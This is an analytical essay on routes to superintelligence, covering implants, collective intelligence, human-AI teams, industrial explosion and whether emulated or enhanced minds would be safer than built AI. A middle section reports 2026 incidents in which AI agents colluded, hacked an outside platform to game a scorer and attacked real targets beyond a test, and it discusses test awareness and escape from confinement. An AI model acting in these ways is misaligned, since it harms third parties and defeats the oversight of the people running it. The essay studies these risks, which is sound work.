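In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a faster connection between brain and computer would do little for thinking or learning unless the rest of the brain improved as well. The eye already sends the brain about ten million bits a second, and a large part of the brain is occupied with interpreting them. Anyone who could build a replacement for that much of the brain would already know how to build AGI, and the AGI would work just as well outside the skull.

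The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister have since estimated the gap. They compared typing, speaking, memorising digits and solving Rubik's cubes, and found that people make task-relevant choices at only about 10 bits a second. They estimate that the senses take in around a billion bits a second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* sets out the calculation for one eye, in which 6 million light-sensitive cells produce about 270 bits a second each, or 1.6 billion in total.

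Jiang explains how such a slow stream of choices can produce complicated behaviour. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn, and carries out each turn with trained movements guided by touch. A better implant could carry out each decision faster, but the person would not make the next one any sooner. Software could pick up words before the person had settled on them, but confirming which ones they meant would also take time.

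This evidence isn't conclusive. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which handles far more information. Jiang notes that everyone in these studies was using an ordinary body, so the brain might form plans faster than anyone has measured. If it does, people could gain more from implants than the 10-bit figure suggests.

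People who hope to merge with AI usually answer instead that the computer would supply the missing processing power. Vinge (2010), in notes for a talk, paraphrased the writer David Brin's version, in which the machine acts as an extra layer of cortex and the organic part supplies desires and goals. Alex Blania, another of Merge's founders, argues that people need such a device in order to use very capable AI to understand more and be more creative. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes such a device as a more direct way for people to express what they want. They want to overcome a real difference in speed, which *Living Together* (2017) puts at about 100 bits a second for human communication and about a billion for a computer's.

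But accepting this answer means largely accepting Bostrom's point. If the computer does most of the thinking and the person sets the goals, the intelligence that grows is an AI, and setting goals doesn't take much bandwidth. If someone spends one minute telling an AI agent what to do and the agent then works for three hours, doubling the speed of the instruction saves 30 seconds out of 181 minutes. Checking the agent's work takes longer, but most of that time is spent understanding it, and a faster connection wouldn't shorten that.

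A brain that grew up with a computer connection might learn to use it better. Vinge suggested in 1993 that researchers give developing animal brains access to simulated neural structures, since an adult brain has no spare machinery for a large new stream of data. Doing this in people would involve the same 20-year wait as genetic enhancement.

### Organisations and the internet as minds

A network could count as superhuman because of what it can do, whether or not it is conscious. Bostrom uses the term "collective superintelligence" for a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields. Aircraft manufacturers and the scientific community already outperform any individual at their own work, but they fall well short of that definition. Such groups do best on problems that can be divided into parts. A thousand competent people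 can check a thousand documents in an afternoon, but they may never have an idea that one exceptional person would have.

Coordination also takes more effort as a group grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a thousand form almost half a million. Organisations manage this with hierarchies and written rules, but lose information at every step because people can exchange only tens of bits a second. In 1993 Vinge suggested software that would treat a working group as a "combination organism". It would keep the group's attention on the project, separate people's expertise from their egos and give everyone a shared database.

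For such a mind to improve itself, its work has to make the network better at the same kind of work. Vinge's real-world example was Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion groups where people who maintained computer systems got advice. Usenet ran on those same systems, so better advice kept them working and allowed them to carry more advice. This loop didn't lead to runaway improvement because each round still depended on people reading and writing at the usual speed.

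A network of people and machines can become more capable by gaining members, organising them better or improving its machines. Vinge pointed out in 2010 that membership is limited to a few billion people, while the machines have much more room to improve. Better organisation can raise output a good deal, but there is presumably a best way to organise any given group, which limits the gains. Only the machines could plausibly keep doubling in capability. Bostrom's more realistic version of an internet that "wakes up" also depends on them, since he imagines years of improvements to search, data formats and software agents adding up to a single intelligence.

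### The chess experiment

Chess shows what can happen to a partnership between a person and a machine when the machine keeps improving. In 1993, Vinge proposed that tournaments admit teams of people and computers, to find out whether a person using a strong program could play better than either alone. Garry Kasparov tried this in 1998, the year after IBM's Deep Blue beat him while he was world champion. He had won a normal rapid match against Veselin Topalov 4–0 a month earlier, but they drew 3–3 when both could consult a computer. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

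In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov thought they won because they were good at steering the programs and using them together, and that this mattered more than being good at chess.

No single match marks when people stopped improving the play of chess programs. Kevin Kelly reported in Wired that teams of people and programs won 53 games at a 2014 tournament, while programs alone won 42. Programs have since become far stronger, and a player who overrules one today will usually choose a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, nearly every game is a draw, so any remaining human contribution rarely affects the result.

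People therefore seem to have remained useful for ten to twenty years after a machine beat the world chess champion. They may not remain useful for as long in other fields. The amateurs' skill was deciding which program to trust in each position, and as the programs improved, that skill eventually added little. AI research has also attracted far more money than chess programming did.

### Whether people improve on AI alone

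*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better, probably because people often can't tell when to overrule it. The losses were largest on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, and teams did better when creating something new.

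Doctors had the same difficulty in a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors could use OpenAI's GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76%, barely more than the 74% for those without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it.

These studies tested models that are now years out of date. If the pattern in the 106 experiments still holds, adding a person will worsen the results on more tasks as models get stronger. But most of the tasks were short and had a known answer, so the studies provide little evidence about choosing which research problem to work on.

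### When the route becomes AI

Suppose a team's output is the sum of what a person and a machine contribute. The two contributions start out equal, but the machine's doubles every year while the person's stays the same. After five years the person contributes 3% of the total, and after ten years 0.1%. By then the team is an AI project with a human member, whether that person uses a keyboard or an implant to work with the machine.

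The human share lasts longer if the machine can't do without it. If people have to make some of the decisions, and no amount of machine work can replace them, the team can't improve faster than people decide. That would still be a distinct route, but a slow one. Rules that require human approval would have the same effect for as long as people followed them, even if the machine could decide better. People might also make the machine's work more valuable without being essential to it, as the chess amateurs did. That kind of partnership could accelerate for a while before it turned into the AI route.

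The leading AI companies now fit this description, since each is a network of people and AI systems working on better AI systems. By Vinge's definitions, that is intelligence amplification as much as AI, and it will remain so as long as the researchers' own decisions affect how fast the models improve.

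## Self-expanding industry and the limits of the physical world

The loops described so far all depend on better minds, but production can also expand itself. A larger population can grow more food and invent better tools, which support a still larger population, and in principle factories can build more factories. This kind of loop could transform the world even if no mind involved became smarter. But factories take up land, use up ore and give off heat, so this loop would reach physical limits sooner than software would.

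### The population forecast for November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. With t standing for the year, the curve is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero in mid-November 2026, making the predicted population infinite. The paper's full title gave the day as Friday 13 November, although the margin of error was five and a half years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

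Because the exponent is close to 1, population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. If population replaced ability in the growth equation for research ability, b would be about 1.01.

Von Foerster and colleagues guessed that growth accelerated because a larger population is better at overcoming hunger and disease. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so they multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up. But people can talk to each other, so they can cooperate and copy each other's inventions. The researchers' curve typically missed the historical estimates by only about 7%.

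For decades the actual population was slightly ahead of the forecast. The formula gave 4.7 billion for July 1987, but the population passed five billion that month, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerung wächst bis 2084 auf 10,3 Milliarden. Und was dann?* (2026). That September, Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in Science. For July 2026 the formula gave nearly 500 billion, while the United Nations estimated about 8.3 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026).

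The growth rate had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since halved (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). But the total stayed close to the formula until about 1993, so anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the change about 25 years late.

Von Foerster's formula doesn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children, as Cohen says, but his paper does. It ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady, and calculates that birth rates would have to fall by about half. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) draws on von Foerster's archive and reads the paper as an argument for deliberate self-regulation. Rocha (2026) gives a similar account in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, based on conversations with von Foerster. The actual change was less organised than a peoplo-stat, since couples in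 most countries simply had smaller families. The economy kept growing, but the extra output no longer led to extra people, which broke the loop.

### Three steady modes or one accelerating curve

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson found that a few periods of steady exponential growth, each about a hundred times faster than the one before, fit two million years of economic output well. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, gives doubling times of 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry.

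Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that a new growth mode might appear within a century, with the economy doubling in days. The first jump in growth rate was about 250-fold and the second about 67-fold. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from fifteen years to between three weeks and three months. Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and they don't show what would cause a third.

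Roodman went back to a single curve, fitting an equation like von Foerster's to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with random shocks to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the technical paper, gives a preferred value of 0.55 for b, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. In the model, world output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

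Under the fitted model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69. That figure is valid only if the equation is right, and the equation doesn't fit the last two centuries well. Growth in the 19th century was much faster than earlier data would have predicted, and growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted. The early figures are also very rough. In the forum debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller conceded that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may be no more useful than verbal argument. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks, and could either grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse after damaging something it depends on.

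More recent evidence points the other way. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and equipment don't explain. They found strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by steady amounts (1, 2, 3, 4) rather than steady percentages (1, 2, 4, 8). This corresponds to b = −1 in the growth equation.

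I don't think these findings contradict each other as much as they seem to.

Modern productivity is only one part of growth. Over most of history, a larger economy also produced more workers. Roodman points out that standard economic theory easily explains accelerating growth when past output increases every input, including labour. Falling birth rates broke the link between output and labour, but machines that could do people's work would restore it. A report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy described explosive growth by 2100 as "plausible but far from certain".

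### Molecular assemblers and grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler described the most extreme version of machines that build machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. An assembler would be a molecular machine that puts other structures together atom by atom, including copies of itself. Drexler imagined one that takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy. Ten hours is enough for 36 doublings, which turn one assembler into

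2^36 ≈ 69 billion

The replicator's copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of raw materials. This led to the fear of "grey goo", replicators that escape and consume living things for material.

Some bacteria can double in number in 20 minutes, but they can't keep up that rate for long because they run out of food or poison their surroundings. An artificial replicator would also need energy and the right chemicals, and it would have to get rid of its heat.

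In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix revised this picture in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, arguing that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-moving replicators. A nanofactory could hold its machines in fixed positions and would depend on purified chemicals and outside instructions. It could make the parts for another nanofactory, but it couldn't move around or feed on plants. Building a dangerous replicator would take deliberate effort, and there would be little commercial reason to do it. They were more worried about weapons, which would be easier to build and would attract more money.

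This makes an accident less likely but doesn't rule out runaway replicators. The physicist Michael Nielsen counts the origin of life and the rise of oxygen-producing microbes as two occasions when something like grey goo transformed the Earth. Both changes were very slow by human standards, so they are better evidence that replicators can remake a planet than that replicators could do it in days.

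Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Designing one would take a great deal of intelligence, from people or AI, but its copies could then spread without any. This scenario, known as grey goo, is the clearest case of a runaway process without a superhuman mind, although it would be a disaster rather than progress.

### Factories that build factories

Ordinary-sized robots are a more likely starting point. In 2025 Forethought used the term "industrial explosion" for a loop in which robots build factories that make more robots. It described three stages:

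- AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the workers, and the whole system copies itself about once a year with roughly today's physical technology.
- Molecular manufacturing eventually cuts the doubling time to days or weeks.

A rough calculation shows how demanding the second stage is. The buildings and equipment of a modern economy are worth about three or four years of its output. If robots did all the work and everything they made went into expansion, that stock would double in roughly two to four years, allowing for wear. Doubling every year would require more productive equipment, or a system without the houses and shops that robots don't need. That seems possible under those conditions, but optimistic for the start.

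Robot production is already growing quickly, though people still do much of the work. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot. The supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, or nearly five doublings. Production can't go beyond that until new gear factories are built.

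The robots also need something to direct them. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AGI would do this, because a system that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. People could operate robots remotely instead, but if each robot needs an operator, the number of people still limits the workforce. So in practice the industrial explosion is mostly a continuation of the AI route. It needs AI that can do human work, but that AI doesn't have to keep getting smarter.

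This loop runs away only if each generation of factories copies itself faster than the last. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, think the case for this kind of recursion is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason is that a second factory can double output without any new ideas, so design improvements add to growth that is already exponential. Software lacks this baseline growth because copying a program doesn't make it better. The advantage lasts only as long as there is enough ore, land and energy for more factories.

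### Seven doublings of heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. World energy use is about 20 terawatts, and the Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square metres, so the heat comes to

20 trillion W ÷ 510 trillion m² ≈ 0.039 W/m²

That is trivial today, but after seven doublings it would be about 5 watts per square metre, and after ten about 40. By comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a warming effect of about 4 watts per square metre.

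| Doublings of energy use | Heat per square metre | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if it doubles yearly | Time if it doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 W | about 245 years | 7 years | 7 weeks |
| 10 | 40 W | about 350 years | 10 years | 10 weeks |

If doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3 °C, the usual central estimate, an extra 5 watts per square metre would eventually warm it by nearly 4 °C. Forty watts would add at least 10 °C, even before counting the further warming from extra water vapour and melting ice. Because the oceans take decades to warm, an industry that doubled every year could pass both levels before most of the warming arrived.

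The calculation assumes that the energy comes from fuel, nuclear power or sunlight collected in space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, though they absorb more where they darken pale ground. They are limited by area instead. Averaged over day, night and weather, a panel yields about 40 watts per square metre. Seven doublings would require panels over an eighth of the planet's surface, an area equal to more than 40% of its land, and ten would require covering all land and sea.

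Efficiency could postpone the limit. If the energy needed for each unit of output halved every time output quadrupled, fourteen doublings of output would require only seven doublings of energy use. Industry could also move into space, or people could reflect some sunlight away from Earth, though that would carry its own risks. The limit is therefore not firm, but it suggests that growth on Earth would have to take a different form after roughly a hundredfold or a thousandfold expansion, which would still be far more than enough to transform the world.

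The early doublings would be easy to overlook. A robot industry that started at 2 gigawatts, about the output of two large power stations, and doubled every year would take 13 years to match the world's present energy use, but only seven more to reach the 5-watt mark.

Materials might run short sooner. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, from known reserves of about a billion tonnes. At 128 times that rate, the reserves would last about four months. Builders could use poorer ores, recycled copper or aluminium, which is far more common, so a shortage is more likely to cause delays and higher costs than to set a fixed limit. Pollution could also become serious well before waste heat does. If most of the energy still came from fossil fuels, three doublings would raise carbon dioxide emissions to about 300 billion tonnes a year.

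Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, from an outward one, which uses more and more matter. People could watch an inward explosion without being harmed by it. An outward one would compete with them for resources, even if nothing in it was hostile to them. Von Foerster joked in his paper that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Self-expanding industry could squeeze people in much the same way, with factories rather than other people taking up the space.

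### Dangers that don't depend on who makes the discovery

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that the basic danger comes from the power that advanced science gives to whoever uses it. He thinks the power a superintelligent AI would give its user, or have itself, matters more than whether it would escape human control, which is the focus of much of the debate. An obedient system could do enormous harm if a doomsday cult used it. He applies the same reasoning to brain–computer interfaces and intelligence amplification, which might help against a rogue AI but also create new opportunities for misuse.

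Nielsen's central worry is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that would let a small group with ordinary education and resources cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects that people will eventually find one if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligent AI would speed up the discovery. He uses the atomic bomb to show how surprising such discoveries can be. Before nuclear physics, it would have seemed absurd that bringing together two inert pieces of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city.

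The atomic bomb also shows why a dangerous discovery needn't be a recipe for ruin. Its designers needed huge industrial plants to make the fissile material, and the same obstacle still keeps small groups from building nuclear weapons. Cheap robot factories could weaken that protection even without further progress in physics.

It is hard to test whether recipes for ruin exist. Nielsen admits that if people can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, discovering it doesn't take a superhuman mind, and that researchers have good reason not to publish the details. Whether a discovery is ruinous also depends on the defences in place when it arrives. A disease that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune.

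Engineered pathogens are the best candidate for a hazard common to every route. Nielsen mentions an experiment in which researchers accidentally made mousepox much more lethal, and later work that made it deadly even to vaccinated mice. Better biologists make such discoveries more likely, whether they are AIs, emulations or genetically enhanced people. Genetic enhancement is especially closely tied to this hazard because the tools for reading and editing human DNA overlap with those for altering microbes. Brain–computer interfaces add little danger of this kind unless they make people better at research. Self-expanding industry wouldn't discover a pathogen by itself, but robot laboratories could carry out written instructions for the many people who now lack the handling skills to do so.

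The other physical hazards vary more by route. Runaway replicators require molecular machinery, which any route might eventually produce but no biological route needs. Waste heat depends on the amount of industry, so a few thousand brilliant people wouldn't make it a hazard unless they also set off an industrial explosion.

Nielsen makes a strong case that a well-behaved AI would not be enough to make the future safe, but goes too far in treating control as secondary, because control affects how many people gain dangerous capabilities. Suppose one person in ten million would use a recipe for ruin. If everyone alive had access, about 830 people would use it. If only a thousand people had access, and they were no more dangerous than anyone else, the chance of any of them using it would be about 1 in 10,000. An AI that reliably refused to help with pathogens could keep the number of people with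 access closer to a thousand, as long as nobody could get the same help elsewhere.

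## Whether human-derived minds would be safer than built ones

How far anyone could trust a very powerful mind with dangerous knowledge depends on what that mind wants. The main reason for preferring a singularity that comes through people is an argument about where wants come from:

1. An AI that people build need not share any human value.
2. An emulated or enhanced person starts out with human values.
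3. A superintelligence that grew out of such a person would therefore have human values too, and nobody would need to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend.

Vinge included the hope behind this argument in his list of the best outcomes anyone could ask of a singularity. He hoped that humans would become their own successors and that the memory of their roots would temper any injustice that followed.

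The two steps above support the conclusion only if human values survive the enhancement and are safe in a mind with far more power than any human has had.

### Why a built AI might want something else

The first step is hard to dispute as a claim about what is possible, because being good at reaching goals doesn't determine which goals a system has. The possibility becomes a worry because developers can't write "be kind" into a learned program. They run it on tasks, score the results and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A system that aims to help people and one that aims only at high scores will behave alike wherever the scoring is accurate, so training can't select one over the other. They behave differently where the scoring has gaps, and a more capable system finds more gaps. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a system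 with a slightly wrong goal could resist correction without any ill will.

Vinge doubted that either rules or confinement would make an artificial mind safe. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a mind less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. To show the weakness of confinement, he asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to their escape.

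The prisoner in that example is a person, so a fast enough emulation could escape in the same way, whatever its values. The guards would be much more likely to contain one that ran at only five times human speed, though.

The claim that an AI "need not share any human value" also describes AI in general better than it describes the AI of 2026. The leading models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they train on tasks, so they already have a detailed picture of what people care about. It is still uncertain whether they act on it.

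### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. In the METR report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models, even though they recognised that this was outside their task. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

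This is close to what the argument for misalignment predicts, since the agents kept pursuing the score after it no longer matched what OpenAI wanted. It looks less like an alien mind carrying out a hidden plan. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were somewhat like students cheating on a broken exam, though they also broke into another company to do it. The investigators relied on often unreliable AI tools for much of the reading, so their account of the agents' motives is less certain than their account of events.

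A second incident that month involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the model's hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and it was running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so that rate is not an estimate of how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

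*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were only part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

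The model could state the relevant human value correctly but didn't act on it. This finding matters for the inherited-values argument because it shows that an AI can learn what people value from their writing without reliably acting on it. People also do things they know will hurt others, so the failing isn't unique to machines.

### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

Incidents like these are compatible with a low risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic thinks the risk is low. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the risk rating for catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed but objected to how Anthropic had rated the risk from automated AI research.

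In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Mythos 5 and other models of that time, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned in nearly all situations without anyone having noticed. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks its safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe caused by misalignment that appears only in some situations. If a model were severely misaligned in nearly all situations, Anthropic rates prevention as only "somewhat likely".

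So the low rating rests partly on safeguards and on what the models can't yet do. It is decent evidence that current models won't cause a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence trained by the same methods would have good values. Anthropic itself says that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

Another of its listed limitations is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. On LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, highlights Anthropic's published figure for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal state suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour,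 or in which direction.

A model that suspects a test may behave better or worse as a result. In the AISI incident, the belief that the victims were simulated was part of the reasoning that led to the attack. Test awareness could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model thought it was in a simulation. That seems right, since a model that holds back only when it believes people are real will do harm whenever it mistakes real people for simulated ones.

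### Fang and talon

The second step, that an enhanced or emulated person starts out with human values, is true almost by definition. But human values include more than kindness, so starting with them doesn't guarantee safety.

Vinge hoped that studying intelligence amplification would reveal clearly safer approaches to the singularity, but he reported finding none. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". He added that millions of years of evolution have taught people to see competition as deadly, even where it no longer needs to be. A mind built from nothing might be much more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) noted that many enthusiasts find amplification comforting because they expect to grow smarter along with the change and understand it as it happens. He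 thought that abrupt, extreme amplification would not be especially safe, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but he allowed that it could also come gradually.

Bostrom makes a milder version of the same objection in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, he says that humans are often not very nice and doubts that human nature is a good template. One reader of the notes suggested learning from elephants instead, since they are intelligent but don't hunt or make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

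A human-derived superintelligence could also inherit human cruelty and the desire for revenge. An indifferent AI with the wrong goal might kill people because they were in its way, but it would gain nothing from tormenting them.

Even so, Vinge's remark gives little reason to think built minds would be safer, because a mind that didn't evolve isn't necessarily benign. Animals fight largely over scarce resources, and any mind with ambitious goals would face scarcity too. Training creates pressures of its own, as OpenAI's agents showed, and a model that learns from human writing learns from a long record of violence. Evolution also gave people sympathy, a sense of fairness and love for their children, and most adults who have complete power over a small child don't abuse it. Vinge's point shows that a human origin doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that a human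 origin makes safety more likely.

### Values that change along the way

*Superintelligence 27* lists three claimed safety benefits of brain emulation: its behaviour is easier to predict, it inherits human values, and it might lead to a slower takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability). The speed of each route is a separate question from what the minds would want. Bostrom objects to both of the first two claims.

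Knowing how people behave helps to predict an emulation's behavior only until someone modifies it. Copying a person's values might also take a more faithful emulation than copying the abilities an employer would pay for. An emulated engineer could design excellent chips but have lost most of the original's concern for others. Psychopathy shows that a human brain can combine ability with such a lack of concern. A company would soon notice faults in the chip designs, but might take much longer to notice the missing concern. If the first human emulations combine data from many brains, as Schons expects, there will be no single original whose known character they can be compared with.

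Modification is hard to avoid on this route, because a faithful emulation is only as clever as the person it copies. If researchers try to get past that limit by altering copies and keeping those that score best on intelligence tests, nothing in the procedure selects for kindness, so a change in values will survive as long as it doesn't lower the score. AI training has the same problem when the score doesn't fully capture what the developers want. In that case, the human route postpones the alignment problem until the mind starts to become superhuman.

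Small risks also accumulate. Suppose each round of alteration has a 1% chance of damaging the mind's values in a way that nobody notices. After 50 rounds the chance that they are still intact is

0.99^50 ≈ 61%

and after 100 rounds it is 37%. The real risk wouldn't stay constant. A version with damaged values would help to design its successors and would have no wish to repair them. A smarter version with sound values, on the other hand, might find better ways to protect them, so the risk per round could fall. That favours long pauses between rounds, which would be difficult to keep up if several groups were racing.

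The choice of volunteers might add to the risk. Scanning destroys the brain, so the first living volunteers would probably be unusually willing to take risks. Altering copies at random would also produce many damaged minds, and only someone who wasn't horrified by that would agree to it. Neither trait is desirable in the ancestor of a superintelligence. Scanning the preserved brains of people who had died would remove the need for risk-takers, but the emulations would still have to agree to the experiments.

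A human-derived mind's values might drift even if nothing went wrong. Vinge thought that a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, or it would end up repeating itself like a loop of tape. He asked what fellow-feeling such a mind could have for its original self once it had grown great enough. Some drift might be an improvement, since most adults don't think their values have been damaged by changing since childhood. But unenhanced people would depend on these minds staying kind to them, and would find it hard to judge whether a change in the minds' values was for the better.

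Vinge saw a hint of an answer in a rule he remembered from Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He admitted it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. Each enhanced generation has some reason to follow the rule if it expects a smarter one to come after it, but a mind that expects to remain the smartest has little reason to.

Safe emulations would not be the end of the matter either, because somebody might still build superintelligent AI later. Bostrom thinks this second transition would be less explosive than going straight to AI, since emulations would already be fast and numerous, and that controlling an AI is probably easier when the gap between it and its controllers is smaller. But the world would then run two risks, one after the other. If going straight to AI carried a 20% risk of disaster and the emulation stage carried 5%, emulating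 first would lower the total only if it brought the later AI risk below about 16%:

(1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.80

The percentages are only illustrative, but they show why Bostrom is unsure about emulation overall even though he expects it to make the first transition safer.

### Which kind of mind people can check

Some people would trust a well-tested AI more than any emulated person. Developers can test a model in thousands of situations before releasing it, and retrain it if they dislike the results. They can read the text in which it reasons and, to some extent, its internal state, as in the audit that cheema discusses. Researchers have spent years developing methods for this, but nobody has comparable methods for a brain. Every synapse of an emulation could be inspected in computer memory, but no one knows which pattern of synapses amounts to resentment.

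Testers could also copy, pause and rewind an emulation, as they can an AI. But staging thousands of temptations for an emulated person and erasing the memory each time would be serious mistreatment if the emulation can suffer. It could also give the emulation good reason to resent its treatment if it found out.

Bostrom's version of the case for AI, though, relies partly on the idea that people can carefully design an AI to be understandable. Nobody designed the leading models of 2026 that way, which makes the case weaker. In December AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. Järviniemi and colleagues think invalid justifications like those Mythos 5 gave could make monitoring harder still.

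People who put more trust in human motives reply that tests measure behaviour, whereas the danger lies in situations that no test has covered. Predicting what a mind will do in those situations requires knowing why it behaves well. People can judge each other's motives partly from their own, because human brains work in broadly the same way. Someone who has been decent for forty years, often when nobody was looking, also can't have been behaving well only because they recognised a test. An AI might behave well for reasons no human would have. Yudkowsky once opposed superintelligences modelled on people because he thought they were far too messy to prove safe, but he has since come to think that biological ones offer better chances than AI does.

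This reply holds as long as the person's situation resembles those in which we have observed people. Forty years of decency as a teacher are weaker evidence of how someone would behave with a thousand copies and no superior. Copying also makes it more likely that nearly everyone in a group would be untrustworthy at once. Suppose that 1% of carefully chosen candidates would abuse their position. A thousand different people would include about ten abusers, and the other 990 might catch them. A thousand copies of one person would most likely include none, but there is a 1% chance that nearly all of them would be abusers, with few if any honest colleagues to raise the alarm. Copies of a single AI model have the same weakness.

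### Enhanced people, faithful emulations and modified ones

The inherited-values argument is strongest for ordinary enhanced people. A child selected from ten embryos would have a normal brain, grow up among other people and gain perhaps six IQ points, staying well within the range of intelligence that families, colleagues and courts are used to. Such children would differ from one another as other people do, so they would not all share the same flaw. Some would behave badly, as some people always have, but this would not be an alignment problem.

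The argument weakens as the enhancement grows. Nobody has met a person whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the mean, and selection that strong could shift other traits too. Changing adult brains would depart even further from familiar human minds, because it would alter a character that had already formed. None of these people would be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. If they built an AI that was, they would still face the alignment problem, though they would be better able to work on it.

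If an emulation learns and feels as the original person did, it deserves about as much trust as that person would deserve in the same position, which no person has ever held. Checking whether the emulation is that faithful would take long observation, because errors in its learning rules might not show for months.

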